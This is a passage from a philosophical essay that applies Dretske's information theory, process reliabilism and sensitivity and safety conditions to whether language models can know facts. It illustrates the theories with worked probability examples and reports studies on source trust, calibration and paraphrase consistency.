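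Graham argues that testimony can carry information even though people, unlike tree rings, can choose to lie. He replies that we should hold the speaker's character fixed, as we hold the laws of nature fixed in the case of perception. He says he would not claim to have had waffles for breakfast unless he believed it, because he is "that kind of person". He could lie about his breakfast only in the sense that a sound voltmeter could go wrong.

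Treating training as testimony has another difficulty. Cappelen and Dever point out that a network understands no English when training begins, so it is unclear how it could be told anything in English. Trained models also know things that were not in their training text and reject things that were. They conclude that it is too simple to say that a model is told things in training, but they still regard the text as the model's contact with the world, and compare this to "wearing gloves to get a better grip".

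The first difficulty may be less serious than it looks. A network processes much of its training text after learning a good deal of English from the rest, and children also learn words and facts from the same conversations. In any case, Dretske's definition requires that the information cause the belief, not that the receiver understood the signal when it arrived. The things a model knows without having read them are harder for this account to explain. Some may follow from facts in the text, but others may come from shortcuts like the name rule.

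### A thousand copies or three witnesses

A numerical example shows how much a witness can contribute. Suppose that the composer might have grown up speaking any of eight languages, all equally likely. A witness names the right one nine times in ten, and the errors are spread evenly over the other seven languages, so each wrong answer has a probability of 1/70. If the witness names Finnish, the probability that it was Finnish is

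(1/8 × 9/10) / (1/8 × 9/10 + 7/8 × 1/70) = 0.9.

The equivocation is about 0.75 bits, so the witness transmits about 2.25 of the 3 bits that the fact generates.

Now suppose a thousand websites copy this witness perfectly. The probability remains 0.9, because every copy would repeat any mistake the witness made. Yet each copy the developer leaves in the training text pushes the weights further towards "Finnish".

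Three independent witnesses who all name Finnish do far better:

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 7 × (1/70)³) ≈ 0.99997.

The remaining chance of error is about 1 in 36,000. A fourth witness would reduce it to about 1 in 2 million. That is less than the chance that a given ticket wins Dretske's lottery, and he denies that the holder knows the ticket will lose. No number of such witnesses brings the probability to 1.

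The witnesses also have to make their mistakes independently. If three biographers all guess from the surname, they will all be wrong about the same people, and the second and third add no evidence. So Cappelen and Dever's reply about checking one report against another works only when the reports' errors are independent.

### Holding the witness fixed

A defender of case A can question the figure of 0.9, which comes from treating the schoolfriend as someone who gets one answer in ten wrong. Perhaps she was honest, had a good memory, and had heard the composer speak Finnish every week. If we treat her honesty and memory as channel conditions, like the working battery in Dretske's measuring instrument, she would not have written "Finnish" unless it was true, and the probability is 1.

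This is probably the best argument that information can get through, but it needs a limit on what we hold fixed. If we could hold fixed whatever made a witness right on one occasion, even a lucky guess would carry information. Dretske therefore requires channel conditions to be stable. A good memory may be stable enough, but we cannot rule out a momentary slip of the pen by pointing to a lasting trait. Such slips seem to be part of how the channel normally works, like the Geiger counter's false clicks in Suppes's objection.

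For text from the web, channel conditions seem able to close the gap for some facts but not others. Officials, mapmakers, journalists and residents all write about the capital of Germany, for example, and if it were still Bonn, as it was for West Germany, they would write "Bonn". We can reasonably hold fixed that they are not all wrong together. The training text also contains errors and novels, but these would not make the model answer "Berlin" if the capital were Bonn.

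The composer's mother tongue may appear on only one page. Some pages like it are accurate, but others are guesses or fiction, and nothing stable about the web ensures that this one is accurate. One can hold the author's character fixed, but then the model's answer has to depend on that author and not on whatever page happened to mention the composer. Dretske's theory can therefore count "Berlin" as knowledge more easily than "Finnish", even if both answers are correct and come from accurate text.

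### Paris, France and Italy

Dretske wrote that computers can't distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "Paris is the capital of Italy", which looks like an objection to the claim that information causes models' correct answers. His description fits a database well. It also fits a single step of training, since the algorithm follows the same rule whether the next word is "France" or "Italy".

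It does not describe a trained language model, which makes "France" far more probable. But this could be because "France" follows those words more often in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this difference in frequency. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then measured the probability a network gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every incorrect one his error generator could have produced. A network that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

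When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions a share of 59 per cent. Smaller networks didn't favour the correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions a share of 48.8 per cent, so it didn't favour them either. In another experiment, the correct answers did slightly better than a different false rule, and Krestnikov doesn't know what makes the difference. In larger networks, with up to about 3 billion weights, the correct share fell below 50 per cent when the network could learn which wrong answer went with which problem.

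These networks are tiny compared with DeepSeek-V3, and Dretske's theory doesn't cover mathematical truths, because they could not have been otherwise. Still, the experiments bear on his remark. The 86-million-weight network could separate true from false to some extent when the falsehoods were irregular, but not when they followed the rule in the main experiment. If every text called Paris the capital of Italy, a model trained on them would presumably answer "Italy".

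A child who had read nothing else would do the same, and Dretske added that one can put false sentences into "a person's head" too. A knower, like the employer with the memo, need not be able to tell a true signal from a false one, as long as the signal depends on the fact. Texts about the capital of France do depend on which city is the capital. The remark is therefore no reason to deny that models know things, though it does mean that what they know depends heavily on the text they are trained on.

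### Documents, search results and sensors

The causal chain is shorter when the information arrives in the prompt, as it can in case D. The information then reaches the answer through the activations alone, so it doesn't have to survive training.

A search result shortens only the model's end of the chain, since the page may itself come from a long series of copies. Search can also return pages that disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and other things, and attributed each description to a source. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Repetition adds no information if the copies all come from one witness, as the example of the thousand copies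 shows. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent.

Other tests with supplied text have had similar results. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tried consistently chose the trustworthy source when sources disagreed, and that Llama models tended to favour whichever came first. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how reliable that source was. When the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 per cent, the study's measure of following the wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent for Google's Gemma and from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent for Claude. On Dretske's theory, the source's actual reliability matters, not the stated figure, though it may be sensible to give weight to that figure.

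A sensor can shorten the chain between a fact and a model's answer. Suppose a thermometer in a greenhouse sends its reading to a model's prompt, and the model reports that the greenhouse is at 21°C. Information about the temperature doesn't have to pass through a witness, a copy or a training text. The thermometer has to work, and the model's answer has to depend on the reading. Models that process images can receive information from a camera in a similar way, which brings them close to the perceptual cases Dretske had in mind. If the state that produces such an answer is a belief, his theory gives little reason to deny that it is knowledge.

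## The case that reliability is enough

On Dretske's theory, a model can lack knowledge even when three independent witnesses agree. Anyone who finds this too strict can instead ask how often the model's method produces true answers. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified in the way knowledge requires if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, arrived at it in stages, and his earlier and later theories give different results for a model that guesses from a surname.

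### From causes to success rates

Goldman's 1967 theory of knowledge required the fact to help cause the belief. He dropped this requirement partly because of cases like Henry's. Henry is driving through the countryside when he clearly sees a barn and says "That's a barn". But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché fakes that look exactly like barns from the road. If a fake had stood on that spot, he would have called it a barn too. Most people deny that he knows it is a barn, although a real barn caused his belief.

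Goldman (1976) concluded in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* that people know something only if they can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Because of the fakes, one relevant alternative is that Henry is looking at a fake, and he can't tell the difference. But some possible mistakes don't matter. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund, so he still knows that the dachshund is a dog. Similarly, a model that recalls a composer's mother tongue from accurate accounts can know it, even if it would guess wrongly about a stranger with a Finnish name.

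In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman turned from knowledge to justification. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation don't. Goldman thought this was because only the first three mostly yield true beliefs. On his theory, a belief is justified if such a process caused or sustained it. The process can sometimes fail, so a justified belief can be false. He didn't say exactly how reliable a process must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says only that the share of true beliefs can be below 1 but must be above 0.5, presumably by quite a lot.

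To count as knowledge, the belief must also be true, and Goldman expected some further condition to deal with Gettier's cases. The purest form of the claim that reliability is enough is a simpler theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that leaves out this condition. It holds that people know whatever they truly believe as the result of a reliable process.

Goldman's theory suits language models in one respect. He describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten the evidence. This person may be unable to defend the belief, but Goldman counts it as justified because memory has preserved it. A model is in much the same position with most of what it learned in training, since it no longer has access to the texts.

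### Rating the process or the signal

Dretske agreed that someone can know something without having an argument for it. In a 1989 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines an animal that has inherited a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, and asks what it would gain from a justification for trusting those beliefs. But Dretske asks whether a particular signal leaves any chance of error, while a process reliabilist like Goldman asks how often beliefs formed in the same way are true.

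In the office where colleagues write "Herman" to spare Barbara, an employer who believes every memo will be right seven times in eight. If that is reliable enough, then on the simple version the employer knows who was chosen whenever the memo is true, even if it names Herman. If it isn't, the employer doesn't know even when the memo names Nancy. Dretske, by contrast, would say that the employer knows when the memo names Nancy but not when it names Herman.

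Allowing some error creates a problem with lotteries. A person who expects every ticket to lose is almost always right, so on the simple version, holders of losing tickets who expect to lose know that they will. A reliabilist can raise the threshold, but a large enough lottery will meet any threshold that still allows some error. Goldman's 1976 requirement avoids this result, because nobody can tell a losing ticket from the winning one before the draw.

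Errors also build up when a process has many steps. Suppose a model reasons through ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right when its starting point is correct. All ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Yet the rules in Goldman's 1979 paper can count the conclusion as justified, because each step is reliable. He acknowledged the problem in a note and replied that people formed the ordinary idea of justification without noticing it. That may be true of the ordinary idea, but it is no reason to trust the model's conclusion.

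### The four answers again

In case A, the model recalls "Finnish" from accurate accounts. On the simple version, this is knowledge if the model usually recalls such details correctly, even if the writers it learned from could have been mistaken.

Case B, the guess from the surname, may also be knowledge, since the name rule is right 95 times in 100. If this person had been one of the other five, the same process would have given the model a false belief that was justified but not knowledge. Dretske does not count case B as knowledge. It is not knowledge under Goldman's 1976 theory either, because the model cannot tell this person from someone with a similar name who grew up speaking Swedish.

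According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman combined the two ideas in his 1986 book by requiring that knowledge come from a process that is reliable both in general and in the particular situation. The name rule is reliable in general, but it would fail in a nearby situation where the person's family spoke Swedish. So only someone who thinks general reliability is enough can count case B as knowledge.

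*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes a position between Dretske's and Goldman's that Greco proposed in 2014. On this view, a state carries the information that p if conditions are normal and, whenever they are normal, one is in that state only if p is true. Case B would then be knowledge if misleading surnames were abnormal, but five in every hundred people have one, which hardly seems abnormal.

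Case C, the lucky fiction, is harder for the simple version. Goldman decided, "with some hesitation", to count only what happens inside the believer as part of the process, so the writer who made up the mother tongue is not part of it. If we count training and recall as the model's own process, that process may be just as reliable in case C as in case A, and the simple version counts both answers as knowledge. This seems wrong for case C, because the model is right only by the writer's luck. Goldman's further condition for Gettier's cases could exclude case C, but then reliability alone would not be enough.

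In case D, the double cause, the model has both the surname and an accurate document. Goldman allows a belief to have several lines of causes and requires only one of them to be reliable throughout. The document provides a reliable line if models usually report such documents correctly, and the name rule may provide another. The simple version therefore counts the answer as knowledge without settling how much the document contributed, which Dretske's theory leaves open.

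### Which process?

These verdicts assume that we know which process produced the answer. But only a type of process has a success rate, and every event belongs to many types. Goldman himself saw this difficulty, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argued that it is fatal. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She is forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). People usually get the species wrong when looking through a solid obstruction, but not when it is made of glass.

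Case B has the same problem. Suppose a developer tests the model on 10,000 factual questions, and researchers find a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job, that guesses languages from surnames. Suppose also that the person comes from a mostly Swedish-speaking town, which the prompt doesn't mention. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Description of the process | Questions | Right answers | Success rate |
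|---|---|---|---|
| This model on factual questions | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88% |
| This model on biography | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| This model on mother tongues | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| This circuit on all surnames | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| This circuit on Finnish-sounding surnames | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| This circuit on such surnames from that town | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| This model on this prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% |

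Every description is true of the same answer. If knowledge requires a 90 per cent success rate, the answer counts as knowledge under two of them but not under the other five. A developer can measure a model's success rate under any of them, which is rarely possible with a person, but the measurements don't show which description to use.

Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general rule, give plausible results, and rest on reliability rather than on another standard called by that name. Choosing the description that suits our opinion of each case breaks the first requirement.

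Perhaps we should use the narrowest description of the process that includes everything that causally mattered, but Conee and Feldman offer a counterexample. Jones believes for no reason that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. In fact, only elm leaves have exactly that number of notches, so the narrowest process is perfectly reliable even though Jones is relying on superstition. A circuit could be like Jones if it answered "Finnish" because of the number of letters in a surname and only Finnish speakers had that surname.

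Goldman preferred broader types. He suggested that the process should be able to take beliefs with any content as input, so "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would not count as a separate process. Similarly, one might not treat Finnish-sounding surnames as a separate type. The success rate in case B would then be 80 per cent, or some figure for a still broader type, and the answer would no longer count as knowledge at a threshold of 90 per cent.

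Common sense may help identify the process behind a person's belief. Beddor reports an experiment in which Jönsson showed participants clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up experiment, ratings of how reliable the characters' processes were correlated closely with ratings of how justified their beliefs were. But someone who reads "Finnish" on a screen can't see whether the model recalled it or guessed it from the name, and the network runs through its layers in both cases.

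A proposal by Jack Lyons, which Beddor also describes, seems more promising. Lyons would identify the process by the algorithm the mind carries out and the psychological variables, such as attention, that affect how it runs. For a model, this would exclude the town, because nothing about the town affected the computation. It would also separate recall from the name rule if the network computes them differently. Whether the right figure is 80 or 95 per cent would then depend on whether the network treats Finnish-sounding surnames in a special way. Researchers could at least investigate this, though they might find several correct descriptions of one computation, as Conee and Feldman would expect.

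Dretske avoids this problem by looking at a single signal, but he faces a related choice about how wide a range of signals a channel must get right.

### Does the model's confidence match its accuracy?

A model can also estimate the probability that its answer is right. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, on trivia, science questions and arithmetic problems, with and without accompanying evidence. They asked the models to state their confidence, and also estimated it from the probabilities the networks gave to their answers and from repeated sampling. Without evidence, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was almost the same on all three kinds of question, but its accuracy varied widely. It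 stated 91.5 per cent confidence on trivia and got 94 per cent right, 92.5 per cent on science and got 73 per cent right, and 92.4 per cent on arithmetic and got 24 per cent right. GPT-3.5-turbo stated a lower confidence on arithmetic, 74 per cent, but got only 7.8 per cent right.

In another condition, the researchers supplied text that reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, such as a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's accuracy on science rose from 73 to 88 per cent, while its stated confidence fell slightly, to 90.2 per cent. Following the guesses worked here because the researchers used only correct ones, so the result doesn't show that following other people's guesses is a reliable process. Goldman's "tendency" to yield true beliefs can mean either a process's long-run record or its results in realistic situations, and many guesses would be wrong in both cases.

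These figures describe models from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, but the distinction between calibration and reliability applies to any model. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50 per cent confidence is well calibrated but unreliable. A model can also be reliable but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95 times in 100 but always states 60 per cent. Process reliabilism requires only reliability, so GPT-4o's trivia answers could be knowledge even though its stated confidence did not indicate its accuracy on arithmetic.

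Calibration gives a reliabilist a way to sort answers. If a model is well calibrated, its high-confidence answers have a high success rate, so a user can rely on those and check the rest. But "answers given with 95 per cent confidence" is just one more description of the process, like those in the table. It also doesn't separate recall from guessing, since a well-calibrated model would state 95 per cent confidence when it used the name rule.

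Low confidence may not rule out knowledge. In an example by Colin Radford, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He is right, and he also correctly answers many other history questions he thinks he can't answer. Radford concludes that Albert has learned these facts and knows them without believing them. Others reply that he believes them without realising it, or that he doesn't know them. A model that keeps giving right answers with low confidence may be in Albert's position.

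### Reliable without knowing it

Henry's case is a serious objection to the simple version, because his eyesight is reliable and his belief is true. Describing the process as "recognising barns in this district", which is unreliable, would avoid the objection by choosing the description to suit the verdict. It is better to add Goldman's 1976 requirement and accept that general reliability is not enough.

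A model could be in Henry's situation if most web pages about the members of some orchestra were invented and it happened to learn about one member from an accurate page. Its success rate on biography as a whole might still be high. Having a view of its own reliability would not help the model, since Henry too may be right to trust his eyes in general. The model doesn't know which pages are accurate, just as Henry lacks information about the district.

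Two other objections do concern the believer's view of itself. Beddor retells Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One morning Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and believes it. BonJour argues that this is irrational. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, and if he doesn't, he should regard the belief as an unfounded hunch. In a similar story by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and never checks.

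If these beliefs aren't knowledge, reliability isn't enough for knowledge. Dretske's condition isn't enough either, since Truetemp's belief depends on the temperature and the device may leave no chance of error. A similar implant for a language model would be a sensor that changed its activations directly, so that it gave the right temperature without a reading in its prompt. On BonJour's view, a reliable model with no reason to trust its answers would not know that they were true.

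Lyons replies that a belief not based on inference must, to be justified, come from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints. This excludes Truetemp's device, and BonJour's story suggests that Norman's power is a recent accident too. By this standard, a model's trained recall might qualify, but the implanted sensor would not. Beddor doubts that the origin matters so much. He imagines a species that has evolved clairvoyance and one member who was born without it but acquired it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him as justified as the others'.

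Beddor finds Goldman's reply more attractive. Goldman thinks Norman does have evidence that he isn't clairvoyant, because if he were, he would probably have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out right. Truetemp likewise has good reason to think he is an ordinary person, and ordinary people can't tell the temperature to half a degree. Beddor tests this reply with a clairvoyant baby who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to gather evidence either way, and Beddor is inclined to count his belief as justified.

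On this reply, a reliable system doesn't need a view of its own reliability, but it must not ignore good evidence that it is unreliable. Goldman made a similar point in 1979 with a man whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. He still believes them. They are accurate, and his memory is reliable, but Goldman says the man's beliefs aren't justified, because he should have used the evidence he had. A model could be in the same position if a developer it had good reason to trust wrote in its prompt that its biographical answers were usually wrong, and it kept answering as before.

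Few language models are likely to resemble the baby, since their training text presumably contains many reports of language models making things up. But those reports are about models in general, and evidence that a model has a good record on the particular kind of question could outweigh them.

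## The case that knowledge must be sensitive or safe

Henry has good eyesight, but he could easily have been wrong because there were so many fake barns around him. Some philosophers conclude that knowledge depends more on what the person would have believed if things had been different than on how often a method succeeds.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. If you see a tree in your garden, your belief that it is there is sensitive, because you would not believe it if the tree were not there. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard later defended a different condition, safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock at noon and reads the right time, although the clock stopped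 twelve hours earlier. This belief is not safe, because the person could easily have looked five minutes earlier and wrongly believed it was noon.

Both conditions hold the person's method fixed. Nozick imagined a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him and would have noticed an illness by looking.

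If B(p) means that the person believes p by the method they actually used, the conditions are

sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

safety: B(p) □→ p

Here ¬ means "not", and A □→ B means that if A were so, B would be so. Philosophers evaluate such statements by ranking possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by how close, or similar, they are to the actual one. A person's belief that p is sensitive if the person does not believe p in the closest worlds where p is false, however far away those worlds are. The belief is safe if p is true in all the nearby worlds where the person believes it.

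The formulas for sensitivity and safety are not equivalent, even though each swaps and negates the two parts of the other, because making that change to a "would" statement can change whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with an example by David Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too.

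A belief can therefore be safe without being sensitive. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, you know that 72 golfers will not all hole their first shot on a very difficult hole. Your belief is safe because that could not easily happen. But if it were going to happen, you would still believe beforehand that it wouldn't, so your belief is not sensitive. In Goldman's example of the opposite case, Mary's bad thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because in the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. It is not safe, because in another nearby world she reads the thermometer and gets her temperature wrong.

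Safety theorists disagree about which errors matter. Sosa's formula covers only situations where the person holds the same belief (narrow safety). Williamson and Pritchard also count false beliefs about other things that the same method could easily have produced (broad safety). Williamson allows no errors in nearby situations, while Pritchard allows a few if none are in the very closest ones.

### Safety and information

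Dretske's theory resembles Nozick's, and Dretske proposed a counterfactual condition himself in 1970. But his later theory starts from the signal, while Nozick and Sosa apply their conditions directly to the belief.

These approaches can give different results for the greenhouse thermometer that sends its reading to a model. Suppose a gardener took one of two batteries from a drawer without looking. The one he took works, but the other would have frozen the display at 21°C. The greenhouse is at 21°C, and the model reports this. On Dretske's theory, the reading carries the information that the greenhouse is at 21°C, because the working battery is a channel condition. But the model could easily have received the frozen reading and reported 21°C in a greenhouse at 15°C. Whether the model's belief is safe depends on whether the working battery counts as part of its method.

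In Case C, the lucky fiction, the model's belief can be safe without being based on any information about the person. Suppose her whole family and town spoke Finnish, so that she could not easily have grown up speaking anything else. Then in every nearby situation where the model believes that she spoke Finnish, she did. The belief is narrowly safe, although the writer's invention carried no information about her. It is not broadly safe, because the writer could easily have written "Swedish", and the model would have believed that instead.

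### What counts as nearby for a network

For a person, a nearby situation might be one where they looked at the clock a little earlier. For a network, there are several candidates. The user might have worded the question differently, or the system might have drawn a different random sample from the same probabilities. The developer might have trained the network on the same texts in a different order, or started training from different initial weights. Or the world might have been slightly different, so that the person grew up speaking Swedish.

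Suppose a model correctly answers "Finnish" when asked for a composer's mother tongue. It gives the same answer to every rewording of the question, but half the networks the developer could have trained on the same texts would have confused her with a Swedish namesake. The answer is broadly safe if only rewordings count as nearby cases, and unsafe if other training runs count too.

Rewordings and new samples are more plausibly close possibilities than another training run is, because they happen every day and leave the network unchanged. Another training run would produce a different network, and luck about which network training produces may not prevent knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank teller who sees a robber's mask slip for a moment and recognises the bank's president. She was lucky to get this evidence, but she knows who the robber is. Similarly, the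 network's answer about the composer may be knowledge even if another training run would have left it with no memory of her. The confusion with the namesake is more worrying, because there the same method of learning and recall would have produced a false answer.

Rewording a question does not test whether the model's belief is sensitive, because sensitivity depends on what the model would believe if the facts were different, and rewording does not change the composer's mother tongue. For the same reason, rewording cannot show that the belief is not narrowly safe. If the model answers "Swedish" to a reworded question, it is wrong, but it has not falsely believed that her mother tongue was Finnish. Tests with reworded questions therefore matter only to someone who accepts broad safety.

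### The four answers under both conditions

In case A, recall from accurate accounts, the answer is sensitive if the writers would have written "Swedish" about a Swedish speaker and the model would have repeated it. It is also safe, unless the model could easily have learned from a false account instead.

In case B, where the model guesses from the surname, the answer is not sensitive, because the model would still say "Finnish" if she had the same surname but came from a Swedish-speaking family. The answer may be narrowly safe if her own mother tongue could not easily have been different. But it is not broadly safe, because the same rule gives a false answer for 5% of people with such names, and the model could easily have been asked about one of them instead.

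Case C is narrowly but not broadly safe. It is also not sensitive, because the writer would have invented the same detail whatever language she spoke.

In case D, the double cause, sensitivity gives a clear test where Dretske's definition does not. If she had grown up speaking Swedish, the document would have recorded that. The model's answer is sensitive if the model would then have answered "Swedish", however much the surname also contributed. Safety is less helpful here because both the document and the surname lead to the true answer in most nearby situations.

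### Rewording the question

Researchers can reword a question, although they can't change facts such as a composer's childhood. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions for 13 models, using two factual and two mathematical question sets. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators agreed with these checks in 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling could not cause any differences between answers.

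Average scores hardly changed, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent right with the original wording and 38.4 per cent when the researchers took the most common result across wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the result for the original wording on 13.9 per cent of questions, and at least two wordings had different results on 29.7 per cent. Across all models and question sets, these figures reached about 23 and 47 per cent.

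The researchers classed each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences arose because a model declined to answer. Declining to answer one wording does not make a belief unsafe. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if they could easily have been watching a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. The figure of 29.7 per cent therefore overstates how often GPT-4.1 gave a true answer to one wording and a false answer to another.

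The models in this study are no longer the best available. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, and models were more consistent when they wrote out their reasoning. However, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports similar inconsistency, with models choosing at least two different answers to paraphrases of the same question in 15 to 30 per cent of cases.

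It is unclear what these failures imply about knowledge. Faghih and colleagues take success on at least one wording to suggest that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly holds that a model that answers the original question correctly and fails a paraphrase may have the knowledge but lack a stable response. Someone who accepts broad safety could instead conclude that a correct answer is not knowledge if a small change in wording would have produced a false answer by the same method.

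But the model may have used different methods for different wordings. One wording may lead it to recall an account of the composer's life, while another leads it to guess from her surname. The error would then come from a different method and would not count against the recalled answer. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which method the model used.

### Repeated samples and misleading company

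In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at random sampling and pressure together. In a pilot study, they selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana when asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It changed its answer when the prompt included other speakers agreeing on Jacob Palis.

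Thirty right answers in a row are evidence of broad safety if other random samples count as nearby, but weaker evidence than they seem. A model with a 2 per cent chance of error on each sample would get all 30 right more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Williamson allows no errors in nearby situations, so he would not call such a model's answer safe.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested four models on questions that each had answered with perfect or almost perfect consistency. They scored each question by how well the model answered other questions about related facts. When other speakers in the prompt misled the models, accuracy on the highest-scoring 35 per cent of questions fell by 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the model. On the lowest-scoring 35 per cent, it fell by 23 to 29 per cent. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the loss.

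The questions about related facts come closer to Williamson's version of safety, which also counts errors about similar matters. The pressure test is harder to classify. It approximates a test of safety if people could easily have put such claims in the prompt, and if a model that answers after reading them still uses the same method. A witness who gives in when everyone around her disagrees may still have known what she saw when nobody was pressing her. Similarly, a model that gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer may still have known the right one without that pressure, although Xu and colleagues used simulated speakers and documents rather than insistent users.

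None of these tests shows that an answer tracks the truth. A model that guesses mother tongues from surnames could answer "Finnish" for every wording, in every sample and despite any objection, but it would give the same answer for someone with a Finnish surname who grew up speaking Swedish. A test of sensitivity has to change the fact, or at least compare people who have similar names but different mother tongues. Poerner and colleagues' question about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, was closer to such a test than paraphrased questions about Jean Marais, however many are asked.

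Resistance to pressure can even reduce sensitivity. A model that dismisses every document that contradicts its training avoids being misled but fails to learn when something has changed. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only facts that do not change over time.

### A mayor who leaves office

Many facts do change. Suppose Lind is the mayor of a town in January, when a developer collects a model's training text. In March, a user asks the model who the mayor is without giving it any newer documents, and it correctly answers "Lind". In June, Lind loses an election, and the model still answers "Lind". The June answer is false, so it isn't knowledge. But did the model know in March that Lind was mayor?

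Its answer was not sensitive. If Lind had resigned in February, the answer would still have been "Lind", since nothing after January could affect the model's weights. The resignation is the relevant case because philosophers who ask what would have happened if something were false usually keep the past as it was and change as little as possible. A resignation in February changes less than an election loss years earlier, which would have put somebody else's name in the training text.

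Whether the answer was safe depends on how easily Lind could have left office by March. If she was popular, healthy and halfway through her term, the answer was safe. If she had survived a vote of no confidence in February by a single vote, the answer could easily have been false. Like Russell's stopped clock, the model's weights no longer respond to what they are about. But mayors change much less often than the time does, so an old answer about a mayor can stay safe for months.

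Dretske should say that the weights carry information about who was mayor in January. If the training text depended on who held the office, it carried the information that Lind was mayor then, and the model could know that. It does not follow that she was still mayor in March. If one mayor in a hundred leaves office within two months, the January text leaves at least 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who is mayor in March. One cannot remove this uncertainty by treating her staying in office as a channel condition, because that assumes the fact the user is asking about.

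This result is strict. If a researcher left for the Antarctic in January, most people would say that in March she still knew who her home town's mayor was. Dretske could reply that a sudden resignation is not a relevant alternative, but mayors do sometimes resign. Safety fits the ordinary judgment better in this case. Still, a developer can satisfy all the theories by having the model say that Lind was mayor in January, or by giving it a current news report.

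### Choosing the method

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, mainly because it violates closure. Dretske's theory also violates closure if he is right about the zebra and the painted mule. On Nozick's view, George can know that he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because he would still believe he wasn't one if he were. Safety avoids this result, since both of George's beliefs are safe if no such demon could easily have deceived him.

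Safety also has difficulties. In an example by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta, Smith has misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy, although he knows nothing about Brown. Brown has no musical talent and could not easily win one, so Smith's belief is narrowly safe, but it is true only by luck. A defender of broad safety can reply that the same reasoning also led Smith to the false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

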